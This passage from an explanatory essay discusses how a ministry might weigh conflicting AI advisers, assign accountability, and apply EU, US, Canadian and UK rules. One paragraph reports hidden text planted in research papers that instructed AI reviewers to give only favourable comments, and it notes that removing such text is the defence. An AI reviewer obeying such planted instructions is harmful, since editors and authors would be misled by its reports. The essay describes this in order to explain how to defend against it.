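Finally, she should check one decisive fact outside the panel. A fact is decisive if the result of checking it would probably differ depending on which adviser is right. Suppose she thinks the adviser at 0.9 has a 50% chance of being right about participation. If a check has a 90% chance of supporting the adviser when it is right and an 80% chance when it is wrong, a favourable result raises her probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the check has only a 10% chance of supporting the adviser when it is wrong, the same result raises her probability to 90%.

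Weak checks easily reassure people. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The official should therefore decide before checking what result would count against the adviser. Confirming that the patient survey exists is a weak check, because it would exist whether or not the adviser had read it correctly. A much better check is to phone the people who ran it and ask whether they interviewed anyone outside the scheme.

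## Who answers for the choice between advisers?

If the official makes that call and the ministry adopts the measure, but it fails, parliament will want to know who was responsible. At least four parties shaped the result: the vendors that supplied the advisers, whoever designed the panel, the official who ran it, and the minister who approved the measure.

Any one of them could have stopped it. If the ministry used the median of the five estimates, the panel's answer was 0.70, above the threshold of 0.65.

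| Party | What it controlled | A change that could have stopped the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor | One adviser's answer | An answer of 0.5 instead of 0.9 lowers the median to 0.60 |
| The panel designer | The aggregation rule | The mean gives 0.62 |
| The official | The question and the checks | A stricter definition of "work" might have lowered most of the estimates |
| The minister | The threshold | A threshold of 0.75 is above the median |

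Each party can therefore truthfully say that the measure would not have passed if somebody else had acted differently. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The opposite danger is that all the blame falls on one person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", and a junior official who ran the panel could easily become one.

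Holding each party responsible for what it controlled makes more sense than dividing the blame into shares. The vendor would answer for changing a model without notice, the designer for the rule, the official for the question and the checks, and the minister for the threshold and the decision. But it can be hard to tell who controlled what. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, describes a recruitment platform in which one vendor supplies the core, other companies supply modules, and the employer adds its own language model. The institute advises organisations to document where they draw each system's boundary and to check that their contracts say who is responsible for what.

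### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's main rule on human control of AI, *Article 14* of the AI Act, applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and decide to disregard it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

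Article 14 deals with one system at a time. An official who disregards four advisers and follows the fifth has used the power to override, but the article contains no guidance on whether the choice was good. It requires independent confirmation only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

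*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls on providers, although an organisation's own working conditions can also cause it. A vendor can't control whether an official has time to check its product's advice, even if it warns her not to trust the product too much.

Most policy advice falls outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. The entry closest to the ministry's case covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether a particular person is eligible for essential benefits or services, including healthcare. The ministry is instead asking whether a measure will work nationally. If it later used AI to decide which patients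 could join, that system would be high-risk, and having an official approve each decision would not by itself change that.

In the passage of the draft that comes closest to addressing panels, the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A designer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk tool into parts that look harmless. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so a ministry that built such a panel from ordinary chatbots could be legally responsible for the design. The draft includes no guidance on what to do when the parts disagree.

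None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. It also notes that the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems will not be binding. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

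### Federal rules in the United States

American rules may reach further into policy. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage and buy technology, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) defines this as AI whose output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects any of several interests, including civil rights, access to government services and human life. A national health measure could be such a decision.

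However, a panel creates a loophole, because an agency that weighs five advisers can claim that no single output was the primary basis for its decision. The EU draft closes a similar gap for decisions about individuals by treating the combination as one system, and OMB could do the same for panels.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, ensure human oversight and offer affected people a remedy or appeal, according to a summary in the National Law Review. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) also tells agency heads to delegate accountability for accepting risk to appropriate officials, after an independent review, so an investigator has somebody to question. But these officials are accountable for the risk of using a system, and someone who approved all five advisers may have had no part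 in choosing between their answers.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses, such as who receives a permit. Departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. Because the directive covers decisions in individual cases, it probably would not have applied to the AI summary of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. It also has no procedure for cases where advisers disagree.

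In its AI Playbook, published in February 2025, the British government asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect. These records describe who owns a tool, how it works and how people review its output. A reader could learn from them that the ministry had five advisers, but not that one of them had answered 0.2 to one question. Neither the playbook nor the records standard sets a rule for choosing between the answers.

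### AI reviewers and AI-written evidence in science

Scientific institutions have mostly kept responsibility with people. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI systems as authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. It asks authors to disclose their use of AI. In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for reviews of research evidence took the similar position that reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for the result. This matters to a health ministry whose advisers all cite the same review.

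Research funders have been stricter about the use of AI in assessment. The US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI in June 2023, mainly to protect confidential applications, and UK Research and Innovation adopted a similar ban in 2024. These policies don't cover how to weigh two conflicting AI reviews because they don't allow AI reviews.

Conferences have experimented more. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR, a large AI conference, in which language models pointed out vague criticisms and possible misunderstandings in more than 20,000 human reviews. The reviewers decided whether to change anything. About 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The trial doesn't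 establish that the conference accepted better papers. For its 2026 meeting, another AI conference, AAAI, added one labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to each paper's human reviews. Leaving out the score and recommendation limits the AI's influence on the decision, and because there is only one AI review, the programme committee never has to choose between two.

An editor who did use several AI reviewers could not assume that they had agreed independently. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden text in 17 research papers that told AI reviewers to give only favourable comments. All the AI reviewers on a panel would read the same hidden text, so adding more of them might only add more favourable reviews. Removing invisible text before review is an easy defence, and a human reader is unlikely to follow the instruction.

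### Four safeguards and their costs

Buying from several vendors protects a ministry if one supplier withdraws or raises its prices, but gives only limited protection against shared errors. Each product needs its own contract, security approval and tests. OMB warns agencies that buying through a reseller can also make it harder to learn how a model works. Rules on national origin narrow the choice further. In June 2026 the US General Services Administration replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models that American companies develop and run, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). There may be good security reasons for such a preference, but a panel without foreign models may miss disagreements they would have revealed.

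A ministry could also measure how correlated the advisers' errors are before it chooses the panel. For example, suppose three advisers estimate what share of patients will take part, and none is biased on average. Advisers A and B are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adviser C is typically wrong by 12 points, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with A's. The average of A and B has a typical error of 9.5 points, while the average of A and C has one of 8.5, so the ministry would do better to pair A with C even though C is less accurate than B.

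Agencies in the United States could do this with tests they already have to run. OMB requires them to use their own data in independent evaluations and says that vendors should not have access to it. Comparing which questions each product gets wrong would then cost little. Writing several hundred realistic questions with known answers is expensive, and so is repeating the test when a vendor replaces its model. The questions also stop being secret once an agency sends them to a vendor's servers. OMB offers some protection by banning the use of an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent.

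Publishing dissenting answers costs almost nothing, but officials who expect every answer to appear in a newspaper may stop asking awkward questions, or ask them from a private account. Opponents will also quote the lowest estimate, whatever its quality. A ministry can reduce both problems by waiting until after the decision to publish the answers alongside its reasons for the decision, and by keeping the complete file from the first day so that nobody can later remove an answer.

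Independent audit is the most expensive of the four, and its value depends on how much access the auditor has, as the hidden-objectives experiment showed. Yet OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the internal numbers set in training. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting this data. As a compromise, an auditor could examine the model on the vendor's premises and report only the findings. The auditor should also examine the ministry's file, because a sound model can't make up for a rule someone chose after seeing the answers.

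### Do neutrality rules reduce bias?

The same OMB memo, which carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal contracts for language models to address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies these requirements to the department's purchasing. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

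Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report violations. OMB lets agencies decide whether to also ask for bias test results and tools that compare several models, so an agency can meet the minimum without seeing any measurement of political bias. The memo does not specify which answer to use when two compliant models disagree.

A rule like this could make the panel worse even if it improves each adviser. In the earlier example, the shared bias was 4 percentage points and the advisers' own biases had a standard deviation of 6. If vendors tune their models to pass one neutrality test, they might halve that standard deviation to 3, but they may also increase the shared bias if the test itself is slanted.

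| Situation | Mean squared error, one adviser | Mean squared error, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61 | 25 |
| Own biases halved, shared bias still 4 | 34 | 19.6 |
| Own biases halved, shared bias rises to 6 | 54 | 39.6 |

In the last row, the rule helps a ministry with one adviser but hurts a ministry with five. The panel is worse off whenever the shared bias exceeds about 4.6 points. Its members would also disagree less, so officials would probably trust it more.

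These figures are invented, and a rule could equally reduce a slant that most models already share. OMB's wording prohibits deliberate partisanship but does not prescribe answers, which leaves room for models to differ. The risk of conformity is greater if every agency adopts the same test. Researchers could test for it by giving models from before and after the rule the same questions, some with known answers and some scored against several political standards. If the later models agreed more with each other but were no more accurate on the questions with known answers, the rule would have produced conformity. Until then, agencies would be wise to use several bias tests and publish how each defines neutrality.

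### The ministry's case from question to review

The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested separately or not at all, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

Before anyone consults the advisers, the ministry writes down that the measure "works" if hospital admissions fall by a tenth within a year, and that "enough" patients take part if at least 60% of those invited accept. It names the five products, chooses the median as its rule and sets the threshold at 0.65. It commits to checking the evidence of any adviser whose answer is more than 0.3 from the median, and to inviting twenty randomly chosen patients. It states how it will use the result of the invitations in the calculation, and names the official who will explain the decision.

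Each adviser then answers without seeing the others' answers. The log contains every estimate and its reasons, the date, the exact model version, the instructions and the documents supplied. The median is 0.70, so the measure passes.

The answer of 0.2 triggers a check. As in the earlier disagreement report, officials learn about the foreign trial and the patient survey, and this changes the estimates. The median is now 0.64, and the measure fails by 0.01.

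Then the invitations come back, and sixteen of the twenty patients have accepted. If every participation rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is now a 96% chance that at least 60% of patients would accept. The advisers' median probability that the measure works if enough people take part is 0.86. The new estimate is

0.96 × 0.86 = 0.83

and the measure passes. If only eight patients had accepted, the estimate would have been about 0.03.

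The result has gone from yes to no and back to yes. An official who could stop checking at any time could have got either answer without breaking the aggregation rule. The ministry therefore also has to fix the list of checks in advance and complete all of them. The advisers can then discuss their answers if officials still want them to, but the earlier answers stay in the log.

The file then records any remaining dissent, whether from AI advisers or from people. A clinic manager, for example, may think her staff can't handle the extra appointments, a problem none of the advisers considered. The named official writes down which evidence decided the matter and why the dissent did not change the outcome. The minister states why she regards a failure as nearly twice as bad as a success is good.

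A year later, somebody outside the team scores the estimate. An estimate of 0.83 gets a Brier score of 0.03 if the measure worked and 0.69 if it did not. One score is little evidence of the panel's accuracy, and even a long record has a gap, because rejected measures never produce an outcome. A panel that rejected good measures could go undetected for years. Officials can partly fix this by also asking for forecasts of facts they will learn either way, such as how many of the twenty patients will accept.

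The evidence for these steps is uneven. Evidence from epidemic forecasting supports simple fixed rules for questions that recur, and Shu's experiment supports keeping the blind answers. The evidence for checking before discussion comes from two pieces of code. No experiment has tested a dissent file for AI advisers or a fixed list of checks.

Research on people gives some support for naming an official. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a flight simulation were less likely to rely too much on an automated aid when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review, concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain how they decided to an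 audience whose views they don't know. An official who reports to a minister known to favour the measure may just look for reasons to agree, so she should also have to explain her decision to an auditor.

### Urgent, confidential and small-scale decisions

Urgency is a weaker reason to skip checks than it seems. Suppose each month of delay removes a tenth of the benefit of a successful measure, and the ministry can run the policy trial described earlier, which gives the right result 80% of the time. Starting from the panel's median of 0.70, the ministry does better to run the trial than to adopt the measure at once if the trial takes less than about five and a half months, ignoring its cost.

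If an emergency leaves only a day to decide, the ministry can still log blind answers and phone the source of one decisive fact. It should prefer a reversible measure and set a date on which the measure lapses unless somebody renews it. The fixed rule is most useful here if the ministry agreed on it beforehand, because nobody will have time to debate whether to use the median or the mean.

Confidential advice is harder to scrutinize because officials can't publish the answers, and a secure network may carry only one or two models. The three OMB memos exempt national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the neutrality principles to them where practicable. Officials can still keep the full log for a parliamentary committee or a security-cleared auditor, and publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and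 any later change to the file would almost certainly change the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about the advice, but an auditor can use it years later to confirm that nobody has rewritten the log. It can't show whether officials left an answer out at the start.

A small administration may have only one person to write the question, run the panel and score the result. It could keep the full procedure for the few decisions that are most expensive or hardest to reverse, and use two advisers and one good outside check for the rest. Small ministries could also share a bank of test questions, split the cost of an audit and score one another's forecasts. Sharing the panel would save more money, but one error could then mislead all of them. Sharing the test results and letting each ministry choose its own advisers would be safer.
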